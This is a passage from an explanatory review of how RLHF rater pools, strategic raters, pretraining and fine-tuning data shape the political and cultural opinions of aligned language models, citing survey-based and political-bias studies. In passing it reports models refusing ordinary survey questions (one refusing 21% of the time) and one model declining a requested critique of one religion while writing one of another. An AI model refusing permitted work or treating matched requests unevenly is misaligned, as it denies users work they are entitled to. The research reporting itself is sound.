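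A disagreement over values could easily go unnoticed in an average. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, with a margin of error of three points. Suppose one prompt in 25 involved a dispute over values, and the new raters preferred InstructGPT on only 15% of those prompts. Their overall preference would fall only to 82%, within the margin of error. Both groups of raters also came from the same vendors, so they may share biases that the test can't detect. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work with broader groups and on prompts where people disagree.

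### Raters who misreport their preferences

A rater who cares how the model turns out may have a reason to exaggerate. The Bradley–Terry formula treats consistent choices as a strong preference, so someone who would honestly choose X in 60% of comparisons could gain influence by choosing it every time. If that person supplied 12% of the data, X's share of all choices would rise by almost five percentage points.

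*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem mathematically. It assumes that each rater values an answer by adding up its features, using their own weight for each one. The simplest example has two raters, two possible answers and two features, called brevity and warmth here for illustration. Rater 1 values only brevity, and rater 2 values only warmth. Answer X scores 0.5 on both features, while answer Y scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth.

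| | Answer X | Answer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Value to rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to rater 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Value that rater 1 falsely reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if rater 1 misreports | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A training method that maximizes the total picks X if both raters are honest. If rater 1 pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, the method picks Y instead, so rater 1 gains 0.25 and rater 2 loses 0.5. With more raters and features, one dishonest rater can provably make the result almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

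A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case, or 2.5% with 40 raters. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. In the worst case, nearly everyone else might want the opposite of what the voter being followed wants, so the bound isn't an estimate of the loss in a real dataset.

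As a compromise, the researchers propose estimating each rater's weights separately and then taking the median weight for each feature. Exaggerating can move an average a long way, but a rater whose weight is already above the median can't raise the median by claiming an even higher one. This leaves raters with little to gain from lying if certain conditions hold. For example, training must be able to adjust each feature independently, and each rater must supply enough varied comparisons to estimate their weights. Real datasets may not meet the second condition, since the typical PRISM participant made only 19 comparisons.

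The compromise also reduces accuracy. The median can differ from the average the developer wants to maximize, although the researchers show that this gap shrinks as the pool of raters grows. Errors in the individual estimates add up, and the guaranteed limit on them gets looser with more raters, even if everyone agrees. A median can also ignore a sincere minority with strong feelings, because it treats them like people who exaggerate.

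The paper's results are proofs, so they don't show how often raters misreport in practice. Many paid workers probably have little reason to misreport, since they may not know whose model they are training. Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts part of the training data, is a separate threat. Other researchers have tried to counter it with methods that tolerate a limited share of bad data.

### Ways to limit one rater's influence

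A developer can cap how many comparisons each rater contributes, or keep all the comparisons but give every rater the same total weight. Suppose the unequal pool of 30 raters made 10,000 comparisons, so that the five busiest made 1,200 each and the others 160 each. Both methods increase the effective number of raters, but they also leave the developer with less information. The last column in the table applies the effective-number formula to comparisons instead of raters:

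| Method | Effective raters | Effective comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 13 | 10,000 |
| At most 400 comparisons per rater | 25 | 6,000 |
| Equal total weight per rater | 30 | about 5,600 |

The cap discards 4,000 comparisons, which the developer could replace only by hiring and training more people. A larger team also makes close communication harder, which is why Ouyang and colleagues kept their team of full-time contractors small.

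Equal weighting discards no comparisons, but each comparison from a less active rater counts 7.5 times as much as one from a busy rater. A careless person who did little work has as much influence as a careful person who did a lot. Both adjustments require a record of who made each comparison. Zhang and colleagues' table lists Anthropic's public dataset as not disaggregated, so developers who reuse it probably can't make either adjustment.

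Developers can also have several people judge the same pairs. This shows whether a busy rater regularly disagrees with everyone else, although it doesn't by itself reduce that rater's share of the work. It is also expensive. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref has 10,461 pairs with four judgments each, from 227 people. The same number of judgments could have covered four times as many pairs. Ouyang and colleagues gave cost as the reason that most of their comparisons had only one rater. Zhang and colleagues limited the expense by assigning at least ten raters per prompt to a subset of only 2,582 prompts.

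Having several people rate the same output is less useful for finding disagreement if the developer then discards the dissenting ratings, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer3-Preference. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that similar filtering of an earlier NVIDIA dataset raised agreement to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Filtering can limit the influence of a careless or dishonest rater, but it can also remove the honest judgment of the only person in the group with a different background.

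## Whose opinions do aligned models express?

If raters' backgrounds affect a model's values, the effect should show in the finished model's answers to questions about religion, immigration or the role of government. Researchers have therefore given survey questions to aligned models, meaning models tuned to behave as assistants, and compared the answers with people's. Here, a model's "opinions" are patterns in its answers, and the word doesn't imply that the model believes anything.

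### How to measure a match

Much of this research follows the method that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls of Americans and recorded the probability that a language model assigned to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the share of a group, such as Democrats or people aged 65 and over, that chose each answer.

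For each question, they calculated the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that turns one set of percentages into the other. Moving 10% of the answers one step along the scale costs 0.1, and moving them two steps costs 0.2. With N possible answers, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the formula is:

match = average over all questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

Suppose 40% of a group answers "A great deal", 30% "A fair amount", 20% "Not too much" and 10% "Not at all", while a model always answers "A fair amount". To turn the group's answers into the model's, you would move 40% of them one step, 20% one step and 10% two steps. The distance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, and the match is 1 − 0.8 / 3, or 0.73. Other models would get these scores:

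| How the model answers | Distance | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Same percentages as the group | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25% for each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Always "A fair amount" | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Always "A great deal", the group's most common answer | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Always "Not at all" | 2.0 | 0.33 |

The model that answers at random scores higher than the one that always gives the group's most common answer. A model can therefore score high because its answers are about as divided as the group's, even if it doesn't favor the same answers.

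### The first studies

Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans. Every group's opinions were closer to those of the public as a whole than any model's were. On most topics, the models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

The models that OpenAI had tuned with human feedback matched different groups from the base models. These are some of the scores:

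| Model | Very conservative | Moderate | Liberal | Income under $30,000 | Income $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI, base) | 0.811 | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| davinci (OpenAI, base) | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI, tuned) | 0.661 | 0.705 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.708 |
| j1-grande (AI21, base) | 0.805 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.825 | 0.794 |
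| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21, tuned) | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.788 | 0.813 | 0.790 |

text-davinci-003 matched every group worse than davinci did, though people often summarize this result as a shift toward liberals. Its score was 0.11 lower for very conservative people and 0.05 lower for liberals, which left liberals with the higher score. The AI21 models differed in the same direction, but by much less.

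Much of the overall drop probably comes from the tuned model's certainty. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%, whereas real groups are divided. The small base model ada had the highest score in every column, perhaps because its answers were more spread out. To check whether the tuned model also leaned a particular way, the researchers exaggerated each group's most common answers and compared again. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than any large group of Democrats would give him.

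The lean varied by subject. Even text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives on religion. All nine models poorly matched the opinions of some groups, including widowed people, Mormons and people aged 65 and over.

A few months later, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of one of Anthropic's models with those of people in many countries. It used 2,556 questions from two international surveys and a different measure of how far apart the answers were, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

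Here too, the model was much more certain than people are. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't bring the model's answers closer to those of people in Russia, China or Turkey. Asking how someone from Russia would answer brought them closer to Russians' answers, but it also produced caricatures. With that prompt, the model gave a 74% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable", although only about 31% of Russians had chosen it, the same share as among Americans.

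### How much depends on the test

In both studies, the model had to choose its answers from a list, which few users ask it to do. Santurkar and colleagues got similar results when they changed the prompt format and the order of the options, but they warned that the findings might not apply to open-ended conversation.

The best evidence that models' political positions are unstable comes from the Political Compass, a 62-statement online quiz that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the quiz to eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families in 14 languages. They sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other details. Most models still leaned left and libertarian on average, but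 the instructions, language and answer format all strongly affected the results. Models' positions also changed when they reasoned in their own words before choosing an answer.

Debevc and colleagues also worked out how the quiz calculates its scores, and found that one statement, about restricting monopolies, doesn't affect them. Their design made random answers average zero on both scales, so a small model that scores near the center may have no consistent views rather than moderate ones.

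This complicates a finding from *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025). The study tested seven open models, including three from Qwen 3, in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions in each. Larger models leaned further toward the libertarian left, though some of that trend could come from larger models answering more consistently. English answers were strongly left-libertarian in nearly all the models, including the largest Qwen model, so the lean isn't confined to models from Western developers. Answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often followed the trend with size less closely or moved the other way. The study didn't test Chinese, so it can't show how Qwen's models answer most of their users in China.

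Models' open-ended answers can also differ from their multiple-choice ones. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which two older models leaned further right on economics in free text than in multiple choice. A single quiz score is therefore weak evidence of the views users will see in a model's answers, though a lean that persists across hundreds of variations is harder to dismiss.

### Everyday requests in five countries

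The study that led to the Community Alignment dataset deals with this objection most directly. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the replies people prefer with the replies models write when they aren't given a list. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region, and the American sample also matched on race.

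The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "What are some productivity hacks?" Each participant saw 20 of them, with four replies to choose from, in a language of their country. Most sets of replies varied on one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

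In each set, two replies leaned in opposite directions, one was balanced, and one was the default reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. Participants scored 1 for choosing the secular or self-expression reply, 0.5 for the balanced reply, and 0 for the traditional or survival reply. Their average scores on the two scales placed them on a map with four quadrants. In all five countries, participants clustered around the balanced center, but a substantial share fell in each quadrant. On these everyday requests, scores on both scales varied widely within countries but little between them.

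Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models, both open and commercial, answer the same requests freely. GPT-4o labeled which way each answer leaned relative to the balanced reply. Its labels matched the researchers' 80 to 91% of the time, depending on the scale and language. In English, all 21 models fell almost entirely in the secular and self-expression quadrant.

The study is best known for finding that the models matched only 41% of human preferences. The researchers took the lowest score any model had on each scale and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. This method overstates the match in one way, because it counts people who are far more secular than any of the models.

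In other ways, the method may overstate how far people are from the models. The main analysis excludes every case where someone chose Llama's default reply. If those replies leaned the same way as the 21 models, the analysis excludes many of the cases where people liked a typical model answer.

Each person's position also rests on few choices. About 70% of the sets used the two scales, so a typical participant's score on each scale came from roughly seven requests, or fewer after the exclusions. Someone who picked at random among the three hand-written replies would average 0.5, but their score on seven requests would have a standard deviation of about 0.15. People with identical tastes could therefore land in different quadrants. Each model's score averaged about three times as many requests, which alone would make the models look more alike than the people. With more requests per person,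 the 41% could have been higher or lower. But noise doesn't explain why people's scores centered on balanced replies while all 21 models fell on the same side.

The models' lean also depended on language. It was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved toward traditional and survival values. Durmus and colleagues had found that switching languages didn't bring their one model's answers closer to those of people in the countries where each language is spoken. The studies used different models, languages and tasks, so their findings don't contradict each other.

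### What reward models prefer

Reward models, which preference optimization often relies on, may have leanings of their own. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly with data gathered between July and September 2024. Elle had each model score every answer option for 493 of the survey questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected, then converted the scores into percentages.

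The reward models best matched the opinions of Americans from the South and those with less formal education. They also matched people with incomes under $30,000 comparatively well, but were worse at matching some religious groups and people at the political extremes. The order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order).

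This is nearly the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models, which were closest to liberal, educated and well-off people. The quirk in the formula may explain the difference. These reward models were trained to score chatbot replies, not survey options. If a model scores all the options about equally, its percentages come out almost even, and even percentages best match groups whose members are divided. They would match people at the political extremes badly, because those people tend to agree with each other more. The base models in the earlier study also matched people on low incomes best. Comparing each reward model's highest-scoring answer with each group's most common one would help show whether the model's scores reflect the group's views or are just nearly equal.

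Elle also compared the reward models with the participants in PRISM. The best match was 0.930 and the worst 0.732, and the choice of reward model affected the match more than the group did. Prompting a reward model to judge as a member of a particular group hardly helped, and in most cases the model matched that group better without the prompt.

### European respondents and newer models

The most detailed recent comparison of models with survey respondents is *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026). It put questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and China's DeepSeek, 20 times each. It then compared each model's most frequent answers with those of 50,116 people in Europe and Israel who took the survey in 2023 and 2024.

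Across the ten models, answers more closely matched the opinions of people who were richer, more educated or living in more Western countries. Occupation and religion also made a difference. A respondent's country predicted how closely the models matched them about as well as 15 personal traits combined, and country and traits together predicted it much better than either alone. A chatbot's answers may therefore match the opinions of a poor, religious person in a Western country less closely than the country's average suggests.

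The average match varied widely between models. It was 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.72 for Mistral Large, 0.63 for DeepSeek V4 and 0.61 for GPT-5.5. Each score measures how close a model's answer is to a person's on the scale, so 0.75 doesn't mean that Claude agreed with people 75% of the time. A model that mostly gives middling answers will seldom be far from anybody. Claude Opus 4.7 also refused 21% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for DeepSeek V4. The researchers therefore also compared the models on only the questions that all ten had answered, and the order at the top stayed the same.

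Some models answered much more consistently than others. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same answer all 20 times on 73% of questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. The researchers asked the questions only in English, so they may have missed the kind of differences between languages that Zhang and colleagues saw.

### Left and right

Other tests place a model on a political scale without comparing it with any group of voters. The test designers choose the midpoint, so a score left of it doesn't prove that the model is left of the public.

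*PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models play out 20 scenarios over several turns, and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Claude averaged 25, Gemini 28 and GPT 29, and seven of the eight leaned significantly left. The exception, xAI's Grok, averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that its average was not significantly different from neutral.

Models' reactions to real politicians are easier to interpret. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians from ruling and opposition groups in 23 countries. They asked nine models to choose a stance on each post in five multiple-choice formats, and to write a reply and a comment. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. Almost all supported posts from the Palestinian ruling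 party, to varying degrees.

The researchers dropped any post on which a model's stance was inconsistent across the formats. This partly addresses the complaint about forced choices, but it also limits the results to the models' steadier stances. A second model classified the written answers, and in a small check it got 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments right. All the posts were in English or translated into it.

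### Developers' own tests

In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published measurements of how models handle political requests, rather than of the opinions models give when asked. At the time, the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported.

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested models on 1,350 pairs of requests, each with one request from the left and one from the right. A model's handling of a pair counts as even-handed if it helps with both requests to a similar depth. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. The requests mainly concerned American politics. Some models ran with their usual system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), while others ran without one.

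Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same pairs, the two models agreed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. This shows that the models graded consistently, but both could miss the same problems. Their scores differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

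OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. On a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (very biased), the earlier models GPT-4o and o3 scored 0.107 and 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Angrily liberal questions led to more biased answers than angrily conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show any political bias, but that figure counts all replies, and most have nothing to do with politics.

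A stricter test gives much lower scores. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, asked models to praise and to criticize matching subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to attack Islam as a whole, offering a narrower critique instead. The researchers scored models on whether they wrote about both sides in the same tone and on how helpful their answers were:

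| Model | Consistent tone | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 79% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31% | 83% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 72% |

These models are newer than the ones Anthropic tested, but they probably aren't less fair. Phan and colleagues look for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side, that a check for equal depth would often miss. GPT-5.5 was the judge, but the researchers report that other leading models ranked the systems in the same order. The tone score falls whichever side is treated better, so it doesn't measure whether a model leans left or right. The developer's name doesn't reliably predict the score, since one version of Grok had the most consistent tone in the table and another the least.

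## Does the rater pool cause those opinions, or does something else?

A common explanation for models' liberal, Western lean is that liberal, Western people rated their answers. Debevc and colleagues describe this as the dominant view among researchers who test models' politics. The usual evidence for it is Santurkar and colleagues' finding that OpenAI's tuned models came closest to the opinions of liberal, educated and well-off Americans.

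OpenAI's figures fit this explanation badly. Of the 18 InstructGPT contractors who seem to have given a nationality, eight were Filipino or Bangladeshi and only three were American. Yet text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released later the same year, gave Joe Biden a higher approval rating than any large group of Democrats would. The mismatch doesn't refute the explanation, because about half the contractors skipped the survey and different people may have rated the later model. In addition, nearly all the respondents had degrees, so they may have been more liberal than most people in their countries.

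### Which studies can show a cause

Raters, the people who wrote the training text and the researchers who write guidelines may share the same opinions, so surveying the finished model isn't enough to separate their influence. Comparing a base model with its tuned version is more informative, but tuning introduces several influences at once, including example answers, preference labels and the instructions used to produce both.

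The best evidence comes from experiments that change one possible cause and keep the rest fixed. Ali and colleagues come closest to testing whether the rater pool is the cause, because they trained otherwise identical models on different groups' ratings, but they measured toxicity and emotional awareness, not political opinions. Bhatia and colleagues did measure opinions, but they varied the training data and algorithms instead of the raters. Other researchers tested rival explanations by changing the starting model or by training on facts instead of preferences. None of these researchers ran the direct test, which would be to train one model on Filipino ratings and another on American ratings, then compare their politics.

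### Separate models for separate groups

Ali and colleagues took gender-related prompts from collections designed to expose harmful or biased behavior and gave them to an open model without safety filtering. They sometimes instructed the model to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. When asked why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid, the model answered that their upbringing and education were to blame.

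The 1,095 participants came from Prolific, about half of them in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers on five scales: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The 27,375 ratings therefore come from 5,475 readings of an answer.

The differences between groups were smaller than they look from the headline figures. The 18% gap between men and women on toxicity is a difference in odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). If 40% of women called an answer toxic, 18% lower odds for men would mean that about 35% of men did. The abstract also says that conservatives rated answers 27.9% higher than liberals did for emotional awareness, but the full table lists 27.9% for sensitivity and 27.1% for emotional awareness. Both are differences in odds.

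Americans and Germans didn't differ significantly on any of the five scales. This counts slightly against explanations based on nationality, though both countries are rich and Western. Seven of the 70 comparisons in the tables passed a threshold that three or four would pass by chance. The gap between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness was the weakest of the seven.

The researchers then used DPO to tune seven small open models separately on each group's ratings, with the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. Only 138 participants were Black, so the comparison of Black and White raters used at most 690 ratings per group. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results.

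Models trained on women's ratings were 3.4 points less toxic, on a scale of 100, than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 5.0 percentage points more often than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings did so 4.7 points more often than those trained on Black participants'. (The paper's detailed results give 3.5, 4.9 and 4.6.) Five points is one answer in 20, so if a group's effect is proportional to its share of the pool, replacing conservatives with liberals in a fifth of the pool would change about one answer in 100.

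Conservative and Black participants had rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower for it. This may be because generous raters approve weaker answers, which gives the model a lower standard to learn from. The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgment. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but it may apply a standard closer to that of White liberals. If so, it would mark down models trained on other groups' ratings for producing what those raters wanted. The experiment is good evidence that different groups' ratings lead to different models, but it can't show which model is better.

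How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whose ratings they used. Participants gave differing ratings to about 85% of the answers, and the researchers tried five ways of dealing with this:

| Ratings used for training | Drop in toxicity (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 |
| Majority's rating for each answer | 15.8 |
| One person's rating for each answer | 14.6 |
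| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

The difference between keeping every rating and keeping only the majority rating was 8.4 points, more than twice the difference between models trained on men's and women's ratings. Keeping every rating also gives the model about three times as many examples, but that can't fully explain the difference, because averaging worked almost as well and leaves one rating per answer, just as majority voting does. Requiring full agreement may have worked poorly because only about 15% of the answers qualified, which left too little data.

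The training algorithm also affected toxicity. When the researchers trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO cut toxicity by 15.9 points, while an alternative called GRPO cut it by 2.0.

### What the starting model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model to output a score. The reward model can therefore keep preferences that the language model had before it was trained on any ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested how well these preferences survive the retraining.

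In earlier work, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

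For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues put 54 such questions to ten leading public reward models. Half were about the best thing and half about the worst. They grouped the answers with a psychologists' word list that separates agency (individual goals, as in "success") from communion (relationships, as in "family"). On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, a Gemma-based model's top ten answers included five communion words and no agency words, while a Llama-based model's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

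Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so the researchers trained their own from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical preference data and settings. After about 77,000 preference pairs, the two reward models still differed, and the gap had stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. In other runs, with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data brought the models closer together, but offsetting the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. By that standard, NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, with 40,476 comparisons, would be too small, while Anthropic's 2022 dataset of about 160,000 would be large enough.

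However, 100,000 pairs isn't always enough. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method was designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, and may have preserved its values too.

The paper's title attributes the difference to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. But the researchers built their reward models from versions of Llama and Gemma that Meta and Google had already tuned as assistants, so the companies' own raters could have contributed. The researchers therefore checked the base models, which had only been pretrained, and found the same pattern in the probabilities those models assigned to the words. So pretraining is probably the origin, although the researchers didn't repeat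 the training experiment with base models.

This study means that two developers could give their reward models exactly the same human choices and end up rewarding different values. It doesn't explain the liberal lean, because a preference for "freedom" over "love" isn't a political position.

### A left lean from factual data

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested for political bias more directly in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They used GPT-3.5 to write 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view of the same topic. Three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data all gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

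The researchers then trained new reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. They used four collections of facts and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open base models. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

Raters' political preferences can't be the direct source of this lean. The training data recorded which statements were true, not which ones people liked, and Pythia's base models hadn't learned from human preferences. The researchers had also removed the few political examples they found. Results from a simple model based only on short word sequences suggested that writing style might explain the lean for one of the four datasets, but not for the others.

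Fulay and colleagues did not determine the cause. The results by topic don't fit well with one possible explanation, that left-leaning statements more often agree with established facts. In the models trained on facts, the lean was strongest on labor unions and not unusually strong on climate change. On taxes and the death penalty, these models favored the right-leaning statements. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 made its left-leaning statements sound more factual.

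Christian and colleagues suggest that the opinions come from pretraining, but their word rankings support this only indirectly. We also can't tell from the 2024 results how much of an ordinary reward model's lean would remain without human preferences, because ordinary reward models and those trained without human preferences score statements on different scales.

### The answers models copy and compare

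Pretraining can't explain all of a model's opinions, because later training can change them quickly. Bhatia and colleagues measured when these changes happen, using 550 questions on 11 topics adapted from the PRISM participants' prompts. At intervals during training, they had each model answer every question five times. GPT-4o then classified the answers as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

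During supervised fine-tuning, the same small Llama model developed different stances depending on which answers it imitated. Training on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, made the model's answers about immigration 38 percentage points more neutral, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of answers written by text-davinci-003, raised neutrality by only one point and support for immigration by 15.

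The datasets differed in the same way. Among the examples related to the 11 topics, 72% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were neutral because a chatbot declined to answer.

People didn't write these answers, but raters may have influenced them indirectly. OpenAI had used human feedback to tune the models that wrote them, so a developer who trains on the answers could pick up some of the OpenAI contractors' values. The common explanation could then be partly right even for a model whose developer never collected a rating. Even if a developer had a diverse rater pool of its own, the pool that mattered would be OpenAI's.

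For the next stage, preference optimization, the researchers used two popular datasets. People labeled one, a sample of 60,908 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data, and a model labeled the other, UltraFeedback. The finding that human preferences barely change a model's stances therefore comes from the Anthropic data alone. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers differed mainly in things like length and tone, not in stance. Anthropic's workers may have held strong views on abortion, but they would seldom have compared an answer that supported it with one that opposed it.

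To test what happens when raters do have that choice, Bhatia and colleagues had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for and one against a position. They then labeled the supportive answer as preferred in one version of the dataset and the opposing answer in another. The table gives the results for the Llama model that had first learned from WildChat, as changes in the share of answers taking the preferred stance:

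| Algorithm | For immigration | Against immigration | For abortion | Against abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +53 points | +46 | +84 | +90 |
| SimPO | +15 | +2 | +43 | 0 |
| PPO | 0 | +8 | −1 | +1 |

DPO greatly changed the model's stances, so preference data can override what a model learned earlier. SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers once it is large enough. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, hardly changed the model's stances, probably because it penalizes departures from the starting model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger changes.

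PPO may sometimes shift opinions more than this. The published tables show much larger shifts for models first trained on Alpaca, including a 42-point rise in opposition to action on climate change. But those tables give identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. A real rater pool would probably have less effect than the labels in this experiment, which were perfectly consistent, because people would disagree about how to rate political answers.

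### When raters' values reach the model

These experiments show that raters' backgrounds can change a model's behavior by a few points on sensitive subjects, but nobody has shown that those backgrounds caused the liberal lean. The starting model and the example answers are at least as likely to have caused it.

A pool's preferences also have to overcome any lean the assistant already has. Halpern and colleagues' idealized formula shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose the raters prefer answer Y by 55% to 45%, so that the reward gap for X is −0.20:

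| X's share of answers before training | After weak optimization (β = 1) | After strong optimization (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 12% |
| 80% | 77% | 35% |
| 95% | 94% | 72% |

With weak optimization, an assistant that starts out giving X 80% of the time barely changes, even though most raters prefer Y. A larger majority has more effect. If 80% of raters preferred Y, the same optimization would lower X's share to 50%.

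The starting model can also weaken the raters' influence through the reward model. If the reward model has inherited a preference of 0.20 for X that training hasn't removed, that preference cancels the raters' 55% majority for Y. The assistant then keeps giving X as often as before, no matter how strong the optimization is.

Raters' values are therefore most likely to influence the assistant when the answers they compare take different positions and the developer collects many comparisons. The training algorithm must also allow large changes to the assistant's initial behavior.

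InstructGPT's Filipino and Bangladeshi contractors could also have influenced its opinions through the example answers they wrote, though OpenAI's instructions and screening would have limited their influence.

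## Do written guidelines or the raters' own values decide what a model learns?

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's contractors detailed instructions and hired them partly for agreeing with its researchers. If those controls worked well, the researchers' values affected the model more than the contractors' values did, whatever countries the contractors came from.

The best argument that written guidelines decide what a model learns is that rating is a job like any other. A company writes the rules, hires people who already apply them much as its staff would, and stops giving work to anyone who doesn't follow them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on data workers in which clients and project managers, who have power over the workers, often chose which values took priority. Raters may defer to the client even in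 cases the rules don't cover, because anyone who wants to keep the job has a reason to guess what the client would like. If this argument is right, a company could replace its American raters with Kenyan ones and get much the same model.

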